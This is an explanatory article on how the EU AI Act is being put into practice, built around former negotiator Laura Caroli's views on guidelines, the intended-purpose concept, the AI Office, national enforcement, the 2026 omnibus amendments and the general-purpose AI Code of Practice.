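# Laura Caroli on enforcing the EU AI Act: guidelines, the AI Office, standards and deadlines

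## Who Laura Caroli is and how she thinks the AI Act should work

Laura Caroli is a technology policy specialist who helped negotiate the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on AI, as an adviser to Brando Benifei. Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, was one of the two "rapporteurs" who led Parliament's side of the negotiations. Since leaving Parliament, Caroli has written and spoken about how the EU is putting the Act into practice. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its rules were to apply only later, and many are too general for companies to follow without further guidance. Much of Caroli's commentary is about what the EU still needs before it can enforce the Act.

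### From Parliament to Washington and back

Caroli holds a doctorate in geopolitics from the University of Trieste. The contributor biography *Laura Caroli* at Tech Policy Press, an online publication on technology and democracy, also lists early posts with an intelligence committee of the Italian Parliament and the Rome think tank Italianieuropei. She worked for Benifei for ten years from 2014, on consumer protection, foreign affairs, defence and digital policy.

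EU legislation is negotiated on two levels. Politicians from Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, meet with the Commission to settle the contested points. Between those meetings, advisers and officials go through the text line by line. Caroli worked at this technical level. *Laura Caroli*, a profile by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), credits her with leading the technical negotiations, while Tech Policy Press has her co-leading them, which fits a law with two rapporteurs. *Inside the AI Act*, a podcast notice from the Irish law firm William Fry, mistakenly introduces her as a co-rapporteur. Only elected members hold that role, and Benifei shared it with the Romanian member Dragoș Tudorache.

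She then became a senior fellow at the Wadhwani AI Center of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. In CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, she compared the AI Act with a vetoed Virginia bill that opponents had attacked as a copy of it, and found the resemblance superficial. She was still at the center on 28 August 2025, when she interviewed the head of the Commission's AI Office for CSIS's *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli*. Bracy reports in *Former AI Act negotiator Laura Caroli on the proposed EU Digital Omnibus* that Caroli had left CSIS and recently moved back to Brussels by the time the Commission proposed amending the Act that November.

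Her present position is less clear. Her Tech Policy Press biography still gives the CSIS post, but CSIS lists her as a former senior fellow. The author note to her May 2026 article, *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, also calls her a former senior fellow. It says she works on AI and public policy and names no current employer. The safest description is a former negotiator who comments on the Act independently. Because she helped negotiate the Act, she knows first-hand why the text looks as it does, and she also has some stake in its reputation.

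### What the Act requires, and of whom

The Act regulates AI mainly according to what people use it for. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk, from uses the law bans to uses it barely regulates.

The original Act banned eight practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. In 2026, legislators added a ninth ban, effective that December, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

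High-risk systems carry the heaviest duties among the systems the Act allows. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that is already covered by the other EU safety laws in Annex I. High-risk systems must meet requirements that Digital Watch's *Unpacking the EU AI Act* summarises as data governance, transparency, human oversight, robustness and accuracy, and they must pass a conformity assessment before they reach the market. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out that assessment itself.

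Transparency duties apply more widely. A chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output as artificially generated.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and serve as the base for many products. Their providers must document the models, give information to companies that build on them, and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce most of the remaining rules.

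Most duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system in its own work. If a software firm sells a supermarket chain a program that ranks job applicants, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The firm has to design, test and document the program as the Act requires. The chain has to follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the program, and tell its workers' representatives about the program if it affects staff.

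The Act staggered these rules over three years. Cooley's *European Unions AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies* (2025), a law firm's briefing, gives the original dates for high-risk systems as August 2026 and August 2027. The full timetable, including these dates, is below.

| Original date | Rules due to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans; the Act's definitions; the duty to give staff a basic understanding of AI |
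| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose AI models; rules on the supervising authorities; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including those for Annex III high-risk systems and the transparency duties; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products; duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |

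Parliament and Council later moved the two high-risk dates, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### A product safety law with rights added

Caroli set out her view of this design in *Will the EU AI Act Work?*, an essay the IAPP published in April 2024, a few weeks after Parliament approved the text. She thought the Act might well fail in practice, but for different reasons than its critics gave.

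Caroli starts with the type of law the Commission chose. With no earlier AI law to copy, it took the model that the EU uses for machinery, toys and lifts, in which legislators write down what a product must achieve and leave the method to technical standards. For instance, EU law requires that an electrical appliance should not burn or electrocute its owner, and a European standard for toasters gives the temperature limits and the tests. A manufacturer can prove safety in some other way, but following the standard is simpler because of the *presumption of conformity*. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains, if a company shows that its product complies with an officially cited standard, authorities and courts presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. A standard with this status is called a *harmonised standard*. The Commission asked two European standards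 organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the harmonised standards for the AI Act.

Legislators added protection for fundamental rights to this model, which is why Caroli calls the result a hybrid. Ordinary product law puts most duties on the manufacturer, fewer on the importer and the distributor, and almost none on the user. Under the AI Act, however, some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a study of whom a high-risk system could harm where they plan to use it. People can also demand a meaningful explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system. The Commission's draft included neither the assessment nor the right to an explanation. Caroli writes that the Commission had assumed consumer law provided adequate remedies, and that Parliament insisted on the assessment.

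Caroli also thinks the Act's articles should stay general, because more prescriptive ones would have aged quickly and left courts no room for interpretation. Article 15, for example, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. No single figure would suit both a tumour detector and a program that marks essays. Standards specify how to meet the articles' requirements, and Commission guidelines help companies and authorities interpret both the articles and the standards.

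She concludes from this that the Act can adapt. The Commission can update most of the annexes without reopening the law, and can do the same for the threshold above which a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk. Only the legislators can change the definitions and prohibitions. Standards bodies can revise a standard faster than Parliament and Council can amend a regulation. Industry leads the drafting of standards, so she expects the drafters to know how to build the systems.

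Caroli's argument is coherent, but if the articles are general on purpose, the Act's practical content depends on documents that did not exist when she wrote. Neither a company nor an inspector can tell from Article 15 alone whether a system is accurate enough. Her argument for the Act's flexibility is therefore also a reason to judge the Act by its standards and guidelines.

Those documents have to meet conflicting demands. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, wrote a month before Caroli that standards must combine detail and legal clarity with enough flexibility for new technology. More detail makes it clearer to a company what it must do, but it also makes a standard go out of date sooner. An article on Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional law, adds that the AI standards, unlike those for toasters, are meant to work across healthcare,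 policing and education, and that a text workable in one of these fields may mean almost nothing in another.

### "AI is not a toaster"

Caroli wrote the essay largely to answer two groups of critics who thought, for different reasons, that product law was the wrong way to regulate AI.

Defenders of privacy and fundamental rights objected that AI makes decisions about people. They argued that a program that helps decide whether someone receives refugee status is not a piece of machinery, and that adding "fundamental rights" to health and safety as protected interests does not make it one. Caroli accepts the premise. She writes that AI is neither a toaster nor a washing machine, and that the final Act therefore requires more of deployers than product law normally would. The same hiring program can be harmless in one company and discriminatory in another, because the effect depends on who applies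 and how much the recruiter defers to the ranking, and only the deployer can see those conditions.

This answer works only where the added safeguards apply, and they apply less widely than the essay suggests. Article 27 of the Act requires the rights assessment from public bodies, from private companies that provide public services, and from deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A supermarket chain that ranks job applicants doesn't have to do one. She also doesn't address a further problem. Engineers can agree on how hot a toaster's casing may get, but industry experience doesn't settle how much difference in rejection rates between men and women is tolerable, because that is a question of law and values.

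Other critics argued that AI changes too quickly for a law that takes years to amend. Unlike a toaster, an AI system changes after its release and passes through several companies before it reaches its user. Caroli replies that the Act is adaptable in the ways described above, and she complains that the critics underestimate how adaptable it is. But her own account of the negotiations partly supports them. She recalls that new developments forced the negotiators more than once to rethink concepts and to add or delete passages. The Commission's draft of April 2021 had no dedicated rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the law was still under negotiation, so legislators could add a chapter on these models. If it had appeared two years later, updating an annex would not have been enough to add those rules.

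Caroli has since defended the Act against the opposite complaint, that product law already covers AI well enough. In early 2026 Parliament wanted to take regulated products out of the Act and leave them to their own safety laws. She told Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, that a chatbot in a doll could then tell a child to do something harmful, and nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable until legislators updated the toy rules. So she thinks the method of product law suits AI, as long as the requirements are written for AI.

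### The flaw she concedes: intended purpose

Caroli objects to one concept the AI Act takes from product law, that of *intended purpose*. Whether a system counts as high-risk under Annex III depends largely on this purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider means the system for, judging by the instructions, sales material, provider's statements and technical documentation. The concept works well for a product with one obvious use, such as a toaster, but Caroli observes that virtually no AI system has one narrow use. Before the Act entered into force, Caroli, who had helped negotiate it, wrote that this flaw could make most of the regulation impossible to implement.

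Suppose a retailer has 400 applications for ten jobs. If it buys a program sold for ranking applicants, the Act works as planned. The seller is the provider of a high-risk system and has to test it, document it and assess its conformity. The retailer is a deployer and has lighter duties.

Suppose the retailer already pays for a general chatbot, and a manager pastes in the 400 CVs and asks for the best thirty. The applicants face the same risk as before, and perhaps a greater one, because nobody has tested the chatbot for screening CVs. But its provider describes it as a tool for drafting, summarising and answering questions, and its terms of use forbid hiring decisions. Its intended purpose is therefore not on the list, so the provider has none of the high-risk duties. If the provider also developed the underlying model, it has the duties of a general-purpose model provider, but those do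 not include checking how the chatbot ranks job applicants.

Responsibility may then pass to the retailer. Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. Lawyers can dispute whether typing a request into a chatbot amounts to such a change. If it does, the retailer has to produce technical documentation and a risk management system for software whose training data it has never seen. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help, but Article 25 releases it from handing over documentation if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. If typing a request is not such a change, nobody owes the high-risk duties, and a rejected applicant cannot use the Act's right to an explanation, because that right covers only high-risk systems. Discrimination and data protection law would still apply. Either way, the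 chatbot's maker benefits greatly from one sentence in its terms of use. Caroli predicted roughly this outcome. She expected that providers would find it easy to claim an unlisted purpose, and that deployers who did not follow the instructions would carry much of the responsibility.

The rationale for the rule is that a chatbot's maker can't test for every use a customer might invent, and that every general chatbot would be a high-risk system if any possible high-risk use were enough. The definition also covers sales material, which limits what a disclaimer can do. A provider that advertises its chatbot to recruiters will struggle to maintain that hiring was never its purpose. The Act has no middle position for uses that a provider doesn't advertise but can easily foresee. It requires providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" only for systems that are already high-risk.

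Caroli asks whether the law could have examined how companies and public authorities manage AI overall, instead of making them treat each high-risk system separately. She does not develop the idea. Under this approach, the retailer would need sound rules for using AI in hiring, whichever tool its managers opened, and the label on the chatbot would matter much less. But the test would be vaguer. Judging whether a whole organisation behaves responsibly takes an inspector more time and discretion than checking a product's file against a standard.

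The legislators kept the concept of intended purpose, which leaves the problem of deciding when a general tool becomes a hiring tool. To address part of this problem, Article 6 requires the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of high-risk and non-high-risk uses.

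## Commission guidelines on banned practices, the definition of AI and high-risk uses

The AI Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on the definition of an AI system, banned practices and high-risk uses. These guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act. They do not bind courts, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority.

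Companies still have good reason to follow the guidelines. *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, a briefing by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, notes that national market surveillance authorities, which will inspect most AI systems, are expected to take the Commission's approach. A company can lawfully read the Act differently, but it may have to defend its reading before an inspector and then a judge.

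In her 2024 essay for the IAPP, Caroli expected guidelines to make general articles usable. Industry asked for more flexibility, including a way to update certain definitions without a new law, and civil society groups asked for the same for the list of bans. Caroli replied that EU law ruled this out. Legislators may leave details to the Commission, but they must settle the essential elements of a law themselves, and she thought letting the Commission rewrite definitions or bans would undermine the democratic process. If a targeted change became necessary, she expected a "quick legislative procedure" could make it without another two years of negotiations.

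Her position depends on a clear difference between interpreting a definition and changing it, but that difference is sometimes hard to see in the Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI.

### What counts as an AI system

The Act covers only software that meets the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). The European Commission published draft guidelines on this definition on 6 February 2025 and a final version on 29 July. The final version, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), divides the definition into seven elements. The Commission counts an email spam filter as an AI system but not a dashboard that displays a company's sales. The table applies the elements to both.

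| Element of Article 3(1) | Spam filter | Sales dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on a machine | Yes | Yes |
| Works with some autonomy | Yes: nobody specifies the verdict on each email | Doubtful: people have specified every calculation |
| May adapt after release | Optional | Optional |
| Has explicit or implicit objectives | To separate spam from other email | To show sales figures |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Yes: it learned patterns from emails that people had labelled | No: it only summarises data |
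| Produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | A prediction that an email is spam | Totals, averages and trends, but no advice |
| Can influence its surroundings | Yes: it can keep an email out of the inbox | Only through the people who read it |

Most of these elements exclude few systems. Any computer is a machine, autonomy rules out only systems that people operate entirely by hand, and a system need not adapt at all. Whether a system counts as AI therefore usually depends on whether it can infer, a capacity the Commission calls indispensable. A system can infer because it learned from data or because it reasons from knowledge that experts encoded, as early medical diagnosis programs did. Software that only carries out fixed rules written by people lacks this capacity.

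The exclusions are harder to follow. The Commission leaves out systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, such as one that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. It concedes that some of these systems use machine learning. Article 3(1) has no performance threshold, so the Commission has added one by interpretation. It also treats "search and optimisation methods" as AI techniques in one paragraph and, a few pages later, excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves.

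The definition of AI matters for credit scoring, which Annex III lists as a high-risk use. Lenders have long used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate whether a borrower will repay. The Commission excludes from the definition systems that improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods", and names logistic regression as one such method. It adds that many years of established use can indicate that a system does only basic data processing. A bank could conclude that its old scoring model is not AI and so is not covered by the Act. A regulator could answer that the passage concerns software for speeding up calculations, not software for judging borrowers. The guidelines support both readings, and the Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically.

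So the Commission cannot amend Article 3(1), as Caroli insisted, but through its guidelines it can change which borderline systems count as AI without a vote in Parliament. A court can reverse such a change, but only if someone brings a case.

### The bans, and emotion recognition at work

The Commission's guidance on the original bans came two days after they began to apply on 2 February 2025. The cover note to the guidelines, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), is dated 4 February but still describes the bans' start as "imminent". It also states that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once translations were ready. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, dates the versions in all EU languages to 29 July 2025. The delay probably did limited damage, because fines for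 breaking the bans became possible only on 2 August.

Article 5 originally prohibited eight practices, which the European Commission lists as follows:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
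- using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
- real-time biometric identification in public places for law enforcement

Several of these have exceptions or conditions. For example, the ban on emotion recognition covers AI systems that infer a person's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, according to the wording quoted in Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025). The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include the workplace ban, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out.

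According to the Commission's examples, as summarised in the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a call centre breaks the ban if it uses software to detect anger in employees' voices, but not if it uses the software only on customers' voices. Because a call contains both voices, the call centre would have to make sure that the software analyses only the customer's. Emotion recognition outside the ban can be high-risk, so the software's provider would still be subject to the Act.

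Now suppose the employees answer customers by text chat. The ban does not cover software that infers anger from the words they write, because the Commission limits the ban to inferences from *biometric data*, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. The ban itself does not mention biometric data, and the limit comes from the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system in Article 3(39). But Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) reports that the Commission's list of prohibited examples includes inferring emotions from keystrokes, meaning the way someone types.

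The Commission also allows a use that falls outside the ban's medical and safety exceptions. HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, an article in a human resources magazine, reports that a call centre may use emotion recognition tools for an employee's personal training if it does not share the data with those responsible for personnel decisions. The allowance is sensible if employees control the results, but an employer who relies on it is trusting the Commission's reading over the ban's plain wording and risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

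Caroli does not appear to have published an assessment of either of the February 2025 guidelines.

### The missed deadline for high-risk uses

Caroli commented on the guidelines for Article 6, which sets the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. The Act required the Commission to publish them by 2 February 2026, but it missed the deadline. Andrews reports in *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* that the Commission said it was still working through months of feedback and would publish a draft by the end of the month. A week before the deadline, Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, had told a parliamentary committee that the AI omnibus, a proposed law amending the Act, would give the Commission more time for guidelines and standards.

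Caroli objected that nobody yet knew whether the omnibus would pass or in what form. Companies had to guess whether the August 2026 date for high-risk rules still held. She said of the guidelines, "It's just not there, and it is supposed to give clarity." She also told Andrews that the delay undermined confidence in the Act and made the Commission look more interested in changing its obligations than in meeting them.

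Nikolay's explanation is stronger for standards than for guidelines. The Commission writes the guidelines itself but depends on CEN and CENELEC to write the standards. Consultation with companies and member states takes time, but the Commission had known the deadline since 2024.

The European Commission missed its new target as well. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May 2026, three and a half months after the legal deadline and twelve days after Parliament and Council agreed on the omnibus. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. In early December 2026, the draft still seemed to be the latest version.

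datalawgy (2026), in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, suggests that the postponement of the high-risk rules may offset the delay. The dates support this for companies that are planning now. Under the original timetable, they would have had six months between the guidelines and the rules for Annex III systems. If the final version appears by the end of 2026, they will have eleven, because those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. But the postponement became law only on 27 July 2026, six days before the old date. Until then, a careful company had to prepare for August with no final guidelines and, before May, without even an official draft. Caroli's criticism was right about that period.

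The final version will also have to explain a change in the law. Whether AI in a regulated product is classified as high-risk often depends on whether it is a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final omnibus, narrows what counts as a safety component by excluding AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, software that shortens waiting times for a lift would normally not count as a safety component, but software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger still would.

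The draft deals only with classification. In its section on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the European Commission promises further guidelines on what providers and deployers of high-risk systems must do. Under the amended Act, guidance for AI in regulated products is due by 1 August 2027, and guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027.

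### Minor tasks and the public register

A system used in an Annex III field is not always high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts systems that do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment, and so do not materially influence the decision. A program that sorts job applications into folders by arrival date could qualify, but one that ranks the applicants could not. The exemption also does not cover any Annex III system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as performance at work.

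Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must document their reasoning and, under the original Act, enter the system in a public EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty. Caroli (2025), in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, asked industry to explain what was so hard about supplying nine points of basic information. She saw registration as a safeguard against companies that use the exemption to avoid the Act without leaving a trace, and predicted strong resistance to the proposal.

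The Commission argued that systems posing no significant risk should not require paperwork. However, the provider alone decides whether the risk is significant. If registration had ended, authorities could still have asked for the provider's written reasoning, but they would first have had to learn that the system existed. The register gives them a list of systems to check.

Parliament and Council kept the registration duty. In the final law, the European Union describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" while reducing the information that providers must supply. That is close to what Caroli wanted, though nothing shows that her criticism caused it. The register does little about the flaw she identified in 2024. A provider has to register if it claims an Annex III purpose but only a minor role, while the maker of a general chatbot does not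 if it disclaims any use in hiring, even if recruiters use the chatbot every day.

### AI literacy

Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to do what they could to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. This duty covered every AI system, even a spam filter. The Commission proposed to replace it with a requirement that the Commission itself and the member states encourage AI literacy. Caroli found the message more worrying than the practical effect. She wrote that, after months of insisting that AI is not a toaster, the EU would be letting providers build a toaster without knowing how it works. She also recalled that member states had resisted any such duty on themselves during the original negotiations.

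The final text keeps companies' AI literacy duty but weakens it. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Commission and member states must help them, and the Commission must publish practical examples. An inspector can still ask a company what training it offers, but will find it harder to argue that the training achieved too little. The old duty already required only best efforts, so companies that trained their staff properly will notice little difference.

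### Legislating quickly: the ban on "nudifier" apps

The omnibus also tested Caroli's 2024 claim that legislators could make targeted changes quickly. Early in 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors. The Commission's November 2025 proposal had not included a ban on systems that generate such images. Irish Legal News reports in *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* that Michael McNamara, Parliament's rapporteur for the omnibus, pushed for one. Parliament and Council agreed on the ban on 7 May 2026. The Council approved the law on 29 June, and the presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July (Radel-Cormann 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*). The ban has applied since 2 December.

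Legislators went from a public scandal to an agreed ban in about four months, and to a ban in force within the year. Caroli's claim holds in this case, but the conditions were unusually good. A suitable bill was already before Parliament and Council, with an August deadline that pushed both to finish, and few politicians wanted to defend nudifier apps. Changing the definition of an AI system would divide them much more, and without an open bill it would first need a proposal from the Commission, which alone can propose EU legislation.

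The new ban also departs from the concept of intended purpose that Caroli had criticised. Unlike the high-risk rules, it can make providers responsible for foreseeable uses they do not advertise. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system meant to create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to create child sexual abuse material. A provider of a general image generator can also break it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of creating the material.

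The ban does not cover cartoonish images, or realistic ones that leave intimate parts covered and show no sexual activity. It also does not specify how much protection is "adequate". The law's introductory recitals suggest measures such as filtering training data, training a model to refuse requests and detecting abuse. They point to the state of the art as the benchmark, which will change as the technology does.

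The guidelines on the ban on AI nudification apps were late again. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced a draft on 2 December 2026, the day the ban took effect, with comments open until 8 January 2027. Companies have to rely on the law and a provisional interpretation of it for at least the first five weeks. Some countries may also be unable to enforce the ban yet. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it.

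## The AI Office and national authorities: powers, staff and the Code of Practice

The AI Act divides enforcement between the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, and national market surveillance authorities, which supervise most AI systems. If a firm builds a program that uses an OpenAI model to rank job applicants, the AI Office checks whether OpenAI has met its duties for the model, and a national authority checks the firm's program.

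Duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the powers the AI Office can now use. The Office can demand documents and information from a provider (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The corrective measures can extend to withdrawing or recalling a model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A provider that ignores a request for information also risks a fine.

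The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three ways to report problems to the AI Office: a complaint tool for the public, a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and another for companies that build on someone else's model. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises both the AI Office and the national authorities.

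### The comparison with data protection law

In her 2024 essay for the IAPP, Caroli argued that the Act's enforcement structure avoids a known weakness of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its EU base leads on cross-border cases. Most large technology companies from outside the EU chose Ireland, so complaints from the whole EU pile up there. Under the AI Act, a national authority can act against a non-compliant system on its own country's market. If a company in Dublin sells a non-compliant hiring program in Spain, the Spanish authority doesn't have to wait for the Irish one.

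Caroli expected this to spread cases more evenly among member states, and she noted that authorities can also investigate jointly. But every country then needs people who can examine an AI system, which Caroli named as her main concern. Under the GDPR, a small country can leave the hardest cases to Ireland. Market surveillance inspectors know how to test products, but she thought their traditional technical skills were not enough for high-risk AI. Ideally, she wrote, each country would have at least a coordinating authority that combined an inspector's technical knowledge with a data protection authority's knowledge of rights.

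Kai Zenner, who advises the German member of the European Parliament Axel Voss and helped draft parts of the Act, was more pessimistic a year later. "Most member states are almost broke," he said in *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* (Riley, 2025). He warned that authorities were losing technical experts to companies that pay far more, and expected the authorities to need at least two to three years to build capacity. He also doubted that governments investing heavily in AI companies would want to enforce the rules against those companies.

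Member states were slow even to set up the structure. They had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and tell the Commission which one would serve as a single point of contact. By March 2026 only eight had notified a contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing. Some of the other 19 may have chosen authorities without completing the notification, so the figure doesn't show how many countries had no enforcer. Still, Belgium, Austria and Croatia were facing complaints about missing enforcement frameworks as late as November. Caroli's structure prevents a backlog of cases in Ireland only if countries such as Spain, Austria and Croatia have authorities that can take them. By late 2025 she considered the states' delays a bigger problem than late standards.

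### More cases for Brussels

The AI omnibus gives the AI Office a larger share of enforcement. The original Act already allowed it to supervise an AI system if the same company had developed the underlying model. Under the new division, as the European Commission describes it, the AI Office enforces the bans and transparency rules for such systems and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle other systems, except those used by EU institutions, which the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees. So the AI Office supervises ChatGPT, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model, while a national authority supervises the small firm's hiring program.

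In the Council, member states accepted a larger role for the AI Office but tried to control how it would work. An early compromise text would have required the Office to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that the next version made this optional. Under that draft, companies could decline to answer a "simple request" for information, but they risked a fine if they answered with distorted data. But the draft also gave the Office's inspectors extensive access to companies' premises, documents and employees, similar to the Commission's access in competition cases.

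When the Commission proposed the transfer in November 2025, Caroli wrote that it "might also be a sign" that member states finally accepted that they lacked the resources to supervise everything. The proposal alone is weak evidence of what governments thought, because the Commission wrote it. Their later behaviour gives her reading more support, since they limited the Office's powers without taking the cases back, and few had finished setting up their own authorities. But governments with enough inspectors might also prefer that Brussels deal with the largest American companies.

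The change weakens Caroli's 2024 argument because, as under the GDPR, a single authority handles many of the cases against the largest providers, though it is now in Brussels rather than Dublin. Whether those cases pile up depends on how many staff the AI Office has and how clearly it can distinguish compliant providers from non-compliant ones. The Code of Practice was meant to help it make that distinction.

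### Why models have a code instead of standards

The Act's articles on general-purpose models are as broad as those on high-risk systems, for which technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. In CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, Caroli explains that standards for models could not be ready in time because the rules were due to apply twelve months after the Act entered into force, and European standards bodies need much longer. They would also have had little to standardise, since AI safety was a young field, risk management was not yet common practice, and few companies had experience with models above the Act's threshold for systemic risk. That threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations used to train a model.

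Legislators instead chose a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that AI companies, independent experts and civil society groups would develop together. Caroli expected the code to work much like a standard until the field matured and real standards replaced it, although it cannot legally provide the presumption of conformity.

The first draft of the Code of Practice appeared on 14 November 2024. Caroli found it balanced but far from detailed. Under the draft, providers of the most capable models would adopt a Safety and Security Framework, a policy for assessing and reducing severe risks, but it did not specify what level of risk would be intolerable. She noted that regulators in aviation or energy can measure such a level and largely agree on it, but that nobody could yet do so for advanced AI. Only 4% of the about 1,000 participants who attended the first plenary represented model providers,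 and Caroli suspected that the real negotiations would take place in separate workshops between those companies and the AI Office.

The second draft of the Code of Practice was twice as long as the first, and Caroli's CSIS analysis, *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, finds it both softer and more prescriptive. Companies had objected to having outsiders test their models before release, so the new draft required this only in limited cases. Groups worried about catastrophic risks still wanted such testing to be mandatory, and Caroli notes that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, agreed. But the draft also told companies to review their safety frameworks every six months instead of every year, although the Act sets no interval. It also suggested that they consider assigning extra engineers to safety research teams, which Caroli called laudable but very intrusive, and feasible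 at best for large companies.

### Her warning and the final code

Caroli warned that if the process went "against" industry, the code would have no legitimacy and would remain a "void and purposeless exercise". Civil society groups and independent experts substantially outnumbered companies in the drafting, but only companies could sign the result, and they were free to refuse. She worried that companies would ignore a code they thought unworkable, and that the failure would damage the credibility of the whole Act, though she did not want the EU to give up its own rules.

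The opposite risk, which Caroli gives less attention, was that the code would suit companies so well that signing it would change nothing. Providers had more influence than their 4% share suggests, because a code without OpenAI or Google would have been a failure for the Commission.

The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used to train it, and Caroli wanted the participants to settle in the code how detailed that summary should be. The final code of July 2025 leaves this out, and the Commission settled it in its own template. She also wanted the code to treat its internal timelines as a common guide for industry, not as requirements that could trigger fines. The final code went back to having providers review their safety frameworks at least once a year, but it kept strict deadlines elsewhere. For example, a first report on a serious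 incident is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Because the code is voluntary, missing a deadline does not automatically break the law, but a company that misses one can hardly point to the code as proof that it complies.

The code appeared more than two months after its legal deadline of 2 May 2025, and only weeks before the rules began to apply. Even so, it had enough industry support to be legitimate by the test Caroli had set. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told Caroli in their August 2025 interview for CSIS that more than 25 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

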